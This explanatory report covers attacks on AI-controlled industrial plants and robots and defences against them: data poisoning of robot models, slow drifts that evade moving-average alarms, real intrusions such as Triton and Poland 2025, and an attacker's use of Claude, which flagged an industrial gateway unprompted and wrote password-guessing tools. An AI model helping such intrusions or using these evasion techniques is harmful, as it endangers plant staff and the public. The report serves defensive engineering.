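The team tested the attack on two VLAs with LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. With less than 2% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 93.2% of the time, and the robots still completed 95.3% of their tasks when the trigger was absent. The attack makes the robot miss its grasp in a way that looks like an ordinary near miss. This error could injure someone only if it happened near a person or with a load heavy enough to cause harm.

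SilentDrift's error builds gradually, but a robot that carries out 50 steps a second finishes a 50-step chunk in one second, too soon for a supervisor to intervene even if she noticed the drift. Shorter chunks would help more than supervision. With ten steps, the same one-millimetre error per step could add up to only one centimetre before the camera could reveal it.

### Why slow harm can go unnoticed

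An attack that lasts for weeks gives people plenty of time to respond, provided that they recognise it. Many monitoring systems make this difficult because they look for sudden changes. Suppose that an AI controller sets the temperature of a furnace, and an alarm sounds whenever the reading differs by more than 2°C from the average of the past seven days. An attacker raises the target by half a degree a day. The average trails a steady rise by three and a half days, so the difference settles at

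0.5 × 3.5 = 1.75°C

and the alarm stays silent. After 60 days the furnace is 30°C too hot. An alarm with a fixed upper limit could have caught the change, but engineers often prefer a moving average because it produces fewer false alarms when the plant's normal conditions vary.

Zeller describes the same weakness in relays that compare the grid's frequency with an average of recent readings, where a slow attack can go undetected because the average shifts along with the frequency. Averaging can also give a fast attack time to act before the relay responds, because the relay needs several readings to distinguish a sudden change from a bad measurement.

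Retraining can cause a similar problem in an AI controller. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that models lose accuracy as a plant's conditions move away from the training data. An owner may reasonably retrain the model on recent data, but if an attacker has been shifting those conditions, the new model will learn to treat the attacker's changes as normal.

People tend to blame gradual damage on wear or poor maintenance. According to *Kinetic cyberattacks damage equipment*, Stuxnet exploited this by damaging centrifuges a little at a time and feeding false readings to the controllers, and it ran for more than a year before anyone identified it as a cyberattack. Checks that don't depend on the controller's data can shorten that delay. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to verify an AI system's output with separate vibration, temperature or voltage readings, or by looking and listening.

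### When a supervisor is too late

The car example assumed that the supervisor responds in two seconds, which is quick. If that is her median response time, half of her responses take longer, and a distracted or tired person may take much longer. Suppose that one response in 20 takes more than 4.5 seconds. At 30 metres a second, the car would travel more than 135 metres in that time, so it hits the lorry before she does anything. A designer who counts her as protection has to plan for the slow responses, because those lead to accidents.

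She also has to divide her time among all the machines she watches. If an attacker hijacks ten cars at once and each needs five seconds of her attention, she turns to the tenth after 45 seconds, by which time it could have travelled 1,350 metres.

False alarms slow an operator's response. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that mistaken alarms from AI systems add to operators' mental load and distract them. An attacker could trigger false alarms deliberately, either to hide a real one or to teach staff over several weeks to ignore them.

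Having hours to respond doesn't help a supervisor who sees the process only through the compromised system, as the operators in Maroochy Shire did. In the tank example, six hours would be enough for someone who could read a separate level gauge and close a valve by hand, but not for someone whose only screen shows a normal level.

Machines that become dangerous within a second or two need fast automatic protection. Liu and colleagues note that software checks on a robot's actions work under strict time limits. If another AI model took one second to approve each command to the car, the car would travel 30 metres during each check.

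Owners can sometimes lengthen t_danger instead. Zeller recommends delaying a circuit breaker from closing again so that the generator's ordinary protection has time to act. He warns that an attacker could avoid the delay by opening one breaker and closing a parallel one, so every breaker that can separate the generator from the grid needs the same protection.

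## What have cyberattacks on industrial plants done, and how likely are more?

Intruders have stopped turbines, cut off heating and destroyed centrifuges. In the well-documented cases, the machines ran on conventional automation, such as programmable logic controllers and protective relays. Nobody has publicly documented an attack on a plant where an AI model chose the set points.

The cases are still relevant to AI controllers, because a model that sets targets for a refinery sends them to the same kinds of PLC over the same kinds of network. A PLC that accepts a false set point from an intruder will do so whether a person or a model normally supplies the real one. Past attacks show how intruders get in, what they can do with the machinery and how owners recover. They offer no evidence on how often an attacker could mislead the model itself, or on whether a model would notice false readings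 sooner than a person.

### From Natanz to a Norwegian dam

The Stuxnet malware, identified in 2010, probably reached Iran's Natanz enrichment plant on USB sticks, because the plant's control network had no internet connection. It searched for Siemens programmable logic controllers in a specific arrangement and changed the speed of the motors that spun the centrifuges, while replaying readings from normal operation on the operators' screens. Outside analysts estimated that about 1,000 centrifuges broke. Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium.

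On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for between one and six hours. Months earlier, they had sent infected email attachments to staff at electricity distributors, then stolen passwords for remote access. On the day, they opened circuit breakers from the operators' screens. They also corrupted the converters that linked the control rooms to the substations, so crews had to drive out and close the breakers by hand.

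A year later, malware known as Industroyer sent the switching commands itself at a transmission substation near Kyiv. The city lost about a fifth of its power for roughly an hour, until staff restored it by hand. The malware also contained a tool for disabling protective relays, but a programming error kept it from working. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers wanted staff to reconnect the lines without that protection, which could have wrecked equipment.

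In January 2024, intruders cut the heating to more than 600 apartment buildings in the Ukrainian city of Lviv in sub-zero weather. They had probably entered through a flaw in a router nine months earlier. They used malware that Dragos named FrostyGoop to send commands to the heating controllers. The controllers then reported false measurements, and the system pumped cold water to the buildings. Repairs took almost two days. With no other heat and an outside temperature of −5°C, the solid building in the earlier cooling example would cool from 20°C to about 5°C in 48 hours.

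The Norwegian case was much simpler. On 7 April 2025, someone opened a valve at a dam on Lake Risevatnet. The dam's control panel was reachable over the internet and had a weak password. An extra 497 litres a second ran out for four hours before staff noticed and closed the valve. The riverbed could carry far more, so nothing flooded. The head of Norway's police security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers.

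Of these five attacks, only Stuxnet is known to have destroyed machinery, and its makers had to know which machines the plant used and how they break. The other four each interrupted a service, which people restored within two days. In both Ukrainian blackouts, they restored power by hand, which would be harder at a plant that an AI controller had run for years.

### Oldsmar

It can be hard to tell whether an attack took place. In February 2021, a sheriff in Florida announced that an intruder had tried to poison the water supply of Oldsmar, a small city near Tampa. An operator had seen the cursor move across his screen and the set point for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that controls acidity, rise from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. He changed it back at once. The sheriff said that the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and that other checks would probably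 have caught the change.

Two years later, the former city manager, Al Braithwaite, called the incident a "non-event" and said that the employee had probably made the change himself by mistake. The FBI said it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. Neither statement rules out an intruder, but a case that officials and journalists had cited for two years as an attempted mass poisoning may have been an employee's mistake. In Maroochy Shire, by contrast, staff mistook an attack for a fault.

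### Poland, 29 December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, intruders attacked wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturing company in Poland. The main account is the unusually detailed *Energy Sector Incident Report*, which CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team, published a month later. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), this was the first cyberattack on Poland's energy sector with a purely destructive aim.

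The intruders entered each wind or solar farm through a device that served as both firewall and remote-access gateway. These devices all accepted logins from the internet with only a password. CERT Polska notes that companies in the industry often reuse passwords across sites, so one stolen password could have given the intruders access to many farms.

Once inside, the intruders attacked the remote terminal units, small computers that report to the regional grid operator and pass on its commands. At most farms they logged in through a factory-set account and installed corrupted software that made the unit crash and restart endlessly. Newer versions could check the digital signature on an update, but no owner had switched the check on. At other farms the intruders deleted the units' files. They also reset the converters that linked older equipment to the network and gave them unreachable addresses,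 which slowed repairs.

The grid operators lost remote control of at least 30 wind and solar farms, but the farms kept generating electricity because the ruined units handled communication and did not run the turbines or solar panels. CERT Polska judges that the intruders had enough access to interrupt generation too, though losing all the farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

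At the larger heat and power plant, which supplies nearly half a million customers, intruders had been active for months and had stolen information about its operations. On 29 December they tried to destroy the data on its computers. Security software had planted decoy files that trigger an alarm when altered. It halted the destruction on more than 100 machines where the malware was already running. The intruders tried again that day with a modified version of the malware, but failed.

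The smaller plant supplies heat to about 50,000 residents. The investigation of the incident there took over three months. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs the attackers' route, which the team had never seen in a real attack.

The intruder's route began at a wind farm, where a mobile router connected the substation to a private mobile network run by the regional grid operator. Many owners trust such networks because they are separate from the public internet. The grid operator required its traffic with the substation to pass through a serial cable, which limits what an intruder can send. But it had set no rule for the router's administration page, which the intruder could reach from the farm's compromised firewall.

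The mobile network also let any connected device contact any other. One of these devices, a PLC with a built-in modem at the heat plant, still had its factory password. From the PLC, the intruder could reach the plant's control system. CERT Polska surveyed other users of such networks and found that the same open configuration was common in Poland.

| Date | What the intruder did |
|---|---|
| 18 December | Began scanning the mobile network; activity inside the heat plant also dates from this day |
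| 21 December, a Sunday | Scanned the plant's internal network, beginning in one part with the address of the main control system |
| 22 December | Tried to log in to two computers, apparently without success |
| 25 December | Connected to three Siemens PLCs, probably to study them |
| 29 December, about 5:30 | Returned to the plant's network |
| About 7:00 | Disrupted the plant's control systems |
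| About 10:10 | Left the network, having made the entry PLC unusable |

After eleven days inside, the intruder switched the plant's PLCs to stop mode and locked them with a password. The steam turbine and the system that treats process water shut down. Staff started repairs at about 7:30, while the intruder was still connected. They reset the PLCs to factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups. The outage was short enough that customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

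Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant that day, and its managers assumed one of them had caused the outage by mistake. They reported it for information only. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew of the others, and it confirmed this from the logs. If the intruder had attacked only this plant, the outage might have been recorded as a contractor's error.

Resetting the PLCs for the repair also erased their logs, which were evidence. Investigators removed the memory chip from the entry PLC but recovered nothing. They traced the route backwards using the mobile operator's records and a log that had survived a factory reset of the wind farm's router.

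Even with so much time, the intruder didn't fully know the plant. He failed to reach some of the motor drives, probably because he looked for their administration pages in the wrong place. He reached two others, but investigators couldn't tell whether he changed anything. Stopping a PLC takes little understanding of the process it controls, and nothing in the account shows that he tried to run the turbine in a way that would break it.

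Investigators also disagree about who carried out the attack. CERT Polska found that much of the attackers' network infrastructure overlapped with that of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which the FBI links to Russia's FSB intelligence service. The security company ESET attributed the attack with medium confidence to Sandworm, another Russian group. CERT Polska considers the similarities to Sandworm's earlier malware too weak to identify the attackers.

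AI had a small part in the campaign. The intruders used a script to destroy files at the manufacturing company, and CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote much of it. The script contained nonsensical comments, and it overwrote only parts of each file, apparently for speed, though this was slower than overwriting the whole file.

### Claude at a water utility

A language model did far more of the work in a January 2026 intrusion at a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reconstructs the intrusion from over 350 files, most of them AI-written scripts. An unknown attacker was using two commercial AI systems to steal data from several Mexican government organisations. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen data.

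The attacker asked Claude to survey the utility's office network. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, software that passes data between the plant's control systems and the offices. Nobody had told Claude to look for industrial equipment, but it recognised the gateway's purpose and recommended it as a priority target, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*.

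The gateway's login page required a single password. Claude read the vendor's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and directed two rounds of automated guessing. Both rounds failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data. Dragos found no evidence that he had reached any control system.

Dragos concludes that AI made the attacker faster and drew attention to industrial equipment that the attacker had shown no meaningful knowledge of. Claude wrote 17,000 lines of attack tools and kept improving them as the attacker reported what had failed, doing in hours what would have taken a person days or weeks. The techniques were already public. Dragos also concludes that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that owners need to monitor their industrial networks. Dragos sells such monitoring, so this conclusion calls for some caution, although the case of the Polish heat plant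 supports it.

A factory password let attackers reach the controls at the Polish plant, while the password guesses in Monterrey failed. If one had worked, the attacker would have had access to a platform for monitoring and controlling water equipment, and would probably have relied on Claude to explain it. The evidence does not show how well Claude would have done so.

### AI scripts and simulated plants

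By August 2026, US agencies were warning of attackers who used AI against Siemens S7 industrial controllers, the same family as the PLCs that the intruder stopped in Poland. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*, the attackers used AI to write scripts that resembled legitimate monitoring tools and could read and change a controller's memory and program. The agencies believe the attackers were studying the controllers to disrupt them later.

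The Record quotes the agencies as calling this "an active threat". But the activity was mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destruction, according to a summary by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University.

Simulations give some idea of how far AI could get in an attack without human help. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute tested models on two simulated networks. On an office network, the best attempt completed 22 of the attack's 32 steps. On an industrial control system, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of seven steps, and no attempt got past the third.

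Those models were released no later than February 2026, and each generation had done better than the one before, so current models can probably do more than the industrial result shows. But the networks had no staff defending them, which made the test easier than attacking a real plant.

AI agents score much higher when they attempt the steps of an attack separately. Alias Robotics, which Víctor Mayoral-Vilches founded, claims that its agent completed 32 of 34 challenges in a 2025 industrial security contest. Such contests break an attack into puzzles that are known to have solutions. In a real plant, an attacker has to work out which steps are needed and complete them in order, and one failure can end the attempt.

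The security company Frenos gave ten AI models descriptions of simulated water and power systems and asked them to plan attacks, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, and the best open model did so in 36.2%. Frenos did not name the models. It acknowledged that they sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have, so "workable" is a generous description. For example, a plan that assumes control of an engineer's computer leaves out the step at which the Monterrey attacker failed.

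### Water, power and refrigerators in 2026

A wave of attacks on American water systems began on 26 July 2026. Intruders locked owners out of internet-connected PLCs by changing passwords and network addresses, and some utilities had to run their equipment by hand, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that water pressure changed in some towns and that officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution.

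At about the same time, hackers forced a small British power plant to shut down for four days. The Telegraph linked them to Iran, according to Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days*. Many security specialists also suspect Iran in the American attacks. US officials had not formally accused Iran by 19 August, and President Trump said he did not believe it was involved and blamed Minnesota, according to Khaleej Times' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked* (2026).

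The most physically destructive attack of the year hit French supermarkets on the night of 11 October. Intruders took over the systems that manage refrigerators and freezers and triggered defrost cycles that heated some units to 50°C. Food spoiled in hundreds of shops, and some caught fire. At one shop near Bordeaux, the heat set off the sprinklers. The manager thought the attack began at about 11 pm, but nobody noticed until a delivery driver found the stock room flooded at 4 am, according to ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*.

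Many of the affected controllers were older models from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss that no longer received updates. Gulf News' *Hackers raise supermarket fridge temperatures to 50°C in massive cyberattack* reports that the authorities had not identified the attackers or how they got in. The head of the Intermarché chain expected losses of tens of millions of euros from a single day. The attack was similar to the case of 1,000 machines with one shared flaw, but the machines may not all have had the same flaw, since controllers from at least two other makers were also targeted.

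### What the counts leave out

These attacks have produced several counts, which measure different things.

| Attack | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| US controllers of one make, 2023 | At least 75, of which at least 34 in water systems | Compromised devices |
| Poland, December 2025 | At least 30 | Wind and solar farms, without the heat plants and the manufacturer |
| Minnesota, 26 and 27 July 2026 | At least 30 | Water-related incidents |
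| United States, July 2026 | More than 100 | Water systems that attackers targeted |
| France, October 2026 | About 500 | Shops that attackers targeted, in initial estimates |

The 2023 figures come from official records collected by Hammer in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, and the French estimate comes from Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems*. The rows can't be added up, because one attacker may account for 30 incidents and a targeted water system may have kept working throughout. Even for a single attack, the number depends on what counts as affected. Retailers counted at least 300 affected shops in the Intermarché group, but its owner said that refrigerators had reached 50°C for six hours in about 150 of them, according to Free Press Journal's *Hackers Turn Hundreds Of French Supermarket Fridges Into Ovens*.

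Many small attacks are probably missing from the record. British law requires only the larger generators to report cyber incidents, and a government source told The Telegraph that the plant shut down in July was "nowhere near" the threshold. The public knows about the shutdown because someone told a newspaper. A plant may also fail to recognise an attack, as nearly happened in Poland.

Counts of physical disruption leave out intruders who have gained access but not yet disrupted anything. Hammer cites a 2024 US warning that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, preparing to disrupt them in a crisis.

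Other errors push the counts up. The Oldsmar incident, for example, may not have been an attack. After publicity, utilities check their equipment more closely and report faults they would once have ignored, which explains part of any sudden rise in reports. Security companies supply much of the information, and they gain customers when the danger looks large. Nobody knows whether these errors outweigh the ones that push the counts down, so the counts cannot be used to estimate a yearly rate of attacks for a particular plant.

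More cyberattacks that disrupt physical equipment are close to certain. Between December 2025 and October 2026, intruders disrupted equipment in Poland, the United States, Britain and France, often through exposed devices or passwords that nobody had changed. Such weaknesses are still widespread. Hammer reports that more than 70% of the American water systems inspected in the months before May 2024 violated basic federal security requirements. There is much less evidence of worse outcomes. An April 2026 US advisory on attacks by Iranian-affiliated groups described altered displays, disruption and financial losses but no catastrophic physical failure, according to Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*.

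### Cheaper reconnaissance and scarce process knowledge

To break a machine on purpose, an attacker usually has to understand the process it belongs to, such as which valve matters, how fast the pressure rises and what will stop it. AI has so far helped mostly with the earlier work of finding a way in. An attacker's preparation time can be written as

T = R / s + K

where R is the time for reconnaissance and writing tools without AI, s is how many times faster AI makes that work, and K is the time needed to learn the process.

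Suppose an attacker who only wants to lock a water utility out of its controllers needs 20 days of reconnaissance (R) and 1 day of other preparation (K). If AI makes reconnaissance ten times faster, total preparation falls from 21 days to 3. An attack designed to destroy a particular turbine might need 60 days of reconnaissance and 240 days of other preparation, so the same speed-up would cut the total only from 300 days to 246, or by 18%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why speeding up reconnaissance should increase crude disruptions much faster than engineered destruction.

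The limited evidence from 2026 fits this pattern. The attackers in Monterrey and the people who wrote the Siemens scripts used AI to find equipment and write tools, and the reported effects in the American water attacks were mostly lockouts and pressure changes. Skilled attackers had trouble with the engineering even before AI. The relay tool in Industroyer did not work, and the 2017 attempt to take over a safety system at a Saudi petrochemical plant, known as Triton, did not go as the attackers planned.

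K is not constant, though. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers once had to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could target it. Claude did that kind of reading in Monterrey. A model can explain a pump's manual as easily as a gateway's, but it can't look up how one plant has modified its pipes over thirty years unless the attacker has stolen a written record of the changes. The intruders at the larger Polish heat plant did steal information about its operations.

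Standard equipment also lowers K. Until about 2021, attackers had to build each destructive attack separately because infrastructure differed so much between countries and industries, the chief executive of Dragos said at a November 2026 press briefing, according to HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも*. The French attackers didn't have to, because many shops used the same controllers. Kevin Tellier, an engineer at the French security firm Synacktiv, said a 15-year-old could have carried out the attack. It required almost no knowledge of refrigeration, because the designers had built in a function that heats the machine.

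The harm an unskilled attacker can do therefore depends largely on whether the equipment has an ordinary command that is dangerous when misused. Opening a valve at the Norwegian dam did no damage because the riverbed was wide enough for the extra water. A defrost cycle destroyed a shop's stock because no safeguard independent of the controller cut the power when the cold room became hot.

AI controllers could further reduce how much an attacker needs to know about the process. An attacker who takes over a PLC has to know what each output does, but one who takes over a robot that obeys spoken orders, or a plant model that accepts goals such as "raise production", can state the desired result and let the controller work out the movements or set points. No recorded attack on a plant has worked this way, but RoboPAIR's users made a robot dog walk without having to calculate its motor currents.

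## What can stop a compromised controller from causing harm?

A protection layer is a device or procedure that can stop a fault from becoming an accident, such as the independent power cut-off that the French supermarkets' freezers lacked. An owner who assumes that an attacker will one day take over the AI controller can judge each layer by whether it would still work afterwards.

Whether a safety layer can stop a compromised controller depends on what the two share. Two layers are independent if whatever defeats one leaves the other working. Suppose a warehouse robot's camera feeds both its AI model and a second model that looks for people. These two layers have little independence, because a bright light shining into the camera can make both fail. A bumper switch that cuts power to the motors uses neither the camera nor the computer, so an intruder with full control of the software can't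 disable it remotely.

### Physical limits

In a relief valve, a spring presses a plug against an opening in a pressure vessel. The valve opens when the pressure on the plug overcomes the spring:

p = F / A

where F is the spring's force and A is the plug's area. A spring that pushes with 1,000 newtons on 10 square centimetres gives way at 10 bar. To change that figure, an attacker would have to go to the valve with a spanner.

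A hardwired interlock works through its physical wiring. For example, the switch on the gate of a robot cell is wired in series with the motors' power supply, so opening the gate breaks the circuit, and no network message can close it again. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues note in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) that safety logic made of relays, which are electrically operated switches, is at reduced risk of cyberattack. They also recommend barriers that need no control, such as walls around a tank to contain a spill.

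Designers can also limit speed mechanically. A 200-kilogram robot moving at 1 metre a second has a kinetic energy of ½mv² = 100 joules. If its motors can drive it at 2 metres a second and only software holds it to 1, an intruder who removes the software limit can raise that to 400 joules. If the gearing limits the robot to 1 metre a second on a level floor, changing the software can't raise its energy there above 100 joules. But the gearing also keeps the robot slow in an empty aisle, which gives its owner a reason to prefer the software limit.

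Physical limits protect only against dangers that the designers foresaw. A relief valve sized for one jammed pump may not release enough if an attacker runs three pumps at once. A limit on a robot arm's force helps little if the arm is holding a blade. The backdoored robot that cut a model hand did not need unusual speed or strength. Fifty newtons spread over 50 square centimetres of a palm exert a pressure of 1 newton per square centimetre, but the same force on a cutting edge of 0.05 square centimetres exerts 1,000 newtons per square centimetre.

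### Triton

A safety instrumented system (SIS) can respond to dangers that a spring-operated device can't handle, such as a hazardous combination of temperature and flow. But an SIS usually contains a computer, so it can be hacked too. In 2017, attackers broke into the SIS of a Saudi petrochemical refinery with malware called Triton. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) names the refinery as Petro Rabigh, although Jeffries and colleagues wrote a few months later that nobody had confidently identified the company.

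According to E&E News, the attackers got into the refinery's office computers through a poorly configured firewall and then moved to the plant's networks. Jeffries and colleagues, citing the security company Mandiant, report that the attackers had been in the office network for at least a year before they reached the safety instrumented system (SIS).

Each safety controller had a physical key switch to protect it against tampering. An engineer could load a new program only when the key was in the position marked "Program". The podcast Darknet Diaries reports that staff had left the keys of six controllers in that position. Its presenter guesses that they were lazy, since the walk from the control room to a controller took ten minutes.

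Triton could reprogram the controllers of the refinery's safety instrumented system so that they would not respond to a dangerous condition, while the plant appeared to run normally. This would have caused no damage unless a dangerous condition also occurred. The attackers could wait for one or try to create it through the refinery's ordinary controllers.

Bugs in the TRITON malware stopped the attackers from going further. The safety controllers they targeted each have several processors that run the same program, and the controller checks that the processors agree. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that Mandiant found the code in these processors failed a validation check, after which the controllers shut the process down. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022)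 also attributes the anomaly to errors in the malware.

The malware caused two emergency shutdowns, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. The department charged Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian military research institute, but the indictment is only an allegation.

The second shutdown came at 7:43 pm on 4 August 2017. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware* describes it as a last-gasp effort to prevent a gas release and a deadly explosion. It also reports that engineers saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. This better fits the technical explanation that the controllers reacted to a fault in their own code, not to dangerous pressure.

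An earlier shutdown could have exposed the attack. But Jeffries and colleagues report that the specialists who supported the refinery's safety system did not at first recognise the failures as a security problem, and that the owner called in security experts only after repeated failures. The FBI says the attackers broke in again after August to find out how the refinery had responded.

Triton shows why a safety system's independence has to protect against deliberate attack as well as breakdown. The refinery's SIS had its own controllers, which would have kept working if an ordinary controller had burned out. But the owner had not properly separated the safety network from the rest, so an intruder in one could reach the other. Controllers that share no mechanical cause of failure can also be exposed to the same attack if they accept commands from the same engineer's laptop. LMU's lecture notes,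 *OT Security Notes* (2026), extend the principle of independence from hardware to software, networks and staff, with different teams engineering and maintaining each system.

An AI controller could remove this separation again. To avoid needless shutdowns, an owner might let a plant model adjust both the temperature target and the SIS's temperature limit. Anyone who took over the model could then raise both together.

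### Keeping attackers away from the safety system

After the Triton attack, the FBI recommended isolating safety systems' networks, keeping their controllers in locked cabinets, and showing operators an alarm whenever a controller's key is in the Program position. For office software that needs readings from a safety system, it recommended a one-way gateway. In one common design, a light source on the plant side sends data to a detector on the office side, and there is no light source to send anything back. An attacker on an office computer therefore can't send commands through the gateway, even with stolen passwords.

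An AI controller that sets targets cannot work behind a gateway that only lets data out of the plant, because its commands have to get in. The owner can instead limit which commands the plant accepts, for example by programming a furnace's programmable logic controller (PLC) to reject any target outside 780 to 820°C. An intruder could still choose the most harmful target within that range.

Digital signatures keep forged updates out, and the key switch blocks unplanned changes to the safety program, but neither protects every part of the controller. Dragos' *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)* describes flaws in the card that connects this make of safety controller to a network. An attacker could replace the card's own software even with the key in the "Run" position. The malicious software could then wait until an engineer turned the key to make a legitimate change,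 and alter the safety program then.

### A simple controller that takes over

Shutting down a whole plant because an AI controller occasionally makes a mistake is expensive. In the Simplex architecture, a simpler controller takes over when the AI's commands could carry the machine past a safety limit. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) explains that the AI controller usually performs better but is too opaque for engineers to prove safe, so they build a safety controller that is simple enough to verify and switching logic that selects which controller commands the machine.

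*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) requires only that the safety controller can keep the machine safe or return it to safety, so the controller does not have to be able to do the AI's job. For the warehouse robot, it might do nothing except brake.

Several times a second, the switching logic reads the robot's position and speed and works out every state that the robot could reach before the next check. This calculation is called reachability analysis. The AI keeps control only if the safety controller could still rescue the robot from all of those states:

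Reach(x, T) ⊆ R

Here x is the robot's current state, T is the time until the next check, and R is the set of states from which the safety controller can prevent an accident.

Suppose the robot is heading for a rack at v = 1 metre a second, with a check every T = 0.1 seconds. Its motors can accelerate it by at most a = 1 m/s², and its brakes slow it by b = 2 m/s². In the worst case, the AI accelerates until the next check and the safety controller then brakes. Ignoring any delay in the brakes, the distance to the rack must be more than

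vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b = 0.1 + 0.005 + 0.3025 ≈ 0.41 metres

The safety controller takes over at 41 centimetres. The calculation behind that distance uses the physical limits of the motors and brakes and assumes nothing about the AI's behaviour, so it holds whether the model has been hijacked or has made a mistake.

A car among other cars has far more possible states, and the computer has to estimate the whole set in a fraction of a second. If the estimate is too large, the safety controller keeps interrupting harmless driving, and if it is too small, the controller takes over too late. Some designers compute the boundary in advance, while *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* computes the reachable states during operation, for a short time ahead. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021)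 replace the advance proof of the safety controller with checks during operation, so a neural network can serve as the backup too. In one case study, the method prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

All these guarantees depend on accurate sensor readings. Engineers can allow for measurement error. If the robot's scanner may be wrong by 5 centimetres, they increase the takeover distance from 41 to 46 centimetres. But an attacker can falsify readings by more than that margin, and the proof then no longer covers the robot's real position. If the scanner is made to report two metres when the rack is 30 centimetres away, the switching logic approves every command until the robot hits the rack.

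The switching logic therefore needs a sensor that the attacker can't corrupt in the same way, such as a separate short-range detector. It also needs its own processor, because an intruder with root access to a shared computer could delete the logic.

What should happen after the safety controller takes over is less clear. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the safety controller keeps control permanently. Their version can return control to the AI and retrain it while the machine is running, and they tested it on a rover in an obstacle field and on an artificial pancreas. This suits an AI that made an ordinary error, but a hijacked one would get another chance to cause harm, so a person should probably inspect it before it regains control.

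### Software that checks the plan

Simplex can keep a robot from hitting a rack, but no limit on speed or distance would stop it from filling a cup with bleach and then serving coffee in it. Each step looks ordinary on its own, and the danger comes from combining them. PROTEA, the plan checker by Altaweel and colleagues, uses a language model as a judge to find such combinations.

PROTEA first cuts the description of the room down to the objects that the plan involves. The judge then decides whether the first action is malicious. If it is not, a second call to the model updates a written record of the room, which might now state that the cup contains bleach. The judge uses this record to assess the next action, and so on to the end of the plan. The robot halts if the judge finds any action malicious.

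To test the method, the team took 750 harmless plans from the household simulator VirtualHome and inserted harmful behaviour from a list of 91 examples that they had written by hand. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They compared PROTEA with a plain method in which the judge reads the whole plan and the full description of the room once, and they scored both on two measures:

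precision = harmful plans flagged / all plans flagged

recall = harmful plans flagged / all harmful plans

| Judge | Precision, plain | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, plain | Recall, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 80.7% | 94.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 75.4% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 68.9% | 95.5% | 94.6% |

With these three models, PROTEA raised more false alarms and caught no more attacks. Because they judged one action at a time, they flagged a robot for walking towards a bin or throwing away clean towels. PROTEA did help the weaker judges. With the plain method, Microsoft's Phi-4 caught only 50.7% of the harmful plans and Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B caught 53.2%. PROTEA's step-by-step checking raised both figures substantially. Altaweel and colleagues therefore recommend different methods for different models.

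False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real home than in the test, because real attacks are rare. If one plan in 10,000 is harmful and the checker wrongly flags 5% of harmless plans, it will raise about 500 false alarms for every attack, and the owner will probably switch it off.

The delay also limits where such a checker is useful. PROTEA took an average of about 25 seconds per plan with GPT-4o-mini and 204 seconds with Grok-3-mini, measured over 18 plans. A household robot can wait 25 seconds before making coffee, but a car in traffic can't wait that long before acting.

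Rules are an alternative to a judge. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which applies general safety rules to the robot's current surroundings and removes plans that break them. Altaweel and colleagues object that rule-based methods need careful definitions and expert knowledge, and that the rules often do not carry over to a new setting. However, an engineer can read a rule and predict its result, which is hard to do with a language model.

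PROTEA assumes that the judge is trustworthy and the description of the room is accurate. If an attacker relabels bleach as water, the judge evaluates a plan to serve bleach as a plan to serve water. PROTEA also needs a plan to check, which a vision-language-action model may not produce. An intruder who sends commands directly to the motors bypasses the check because they never submit a plan.

### Manual operation

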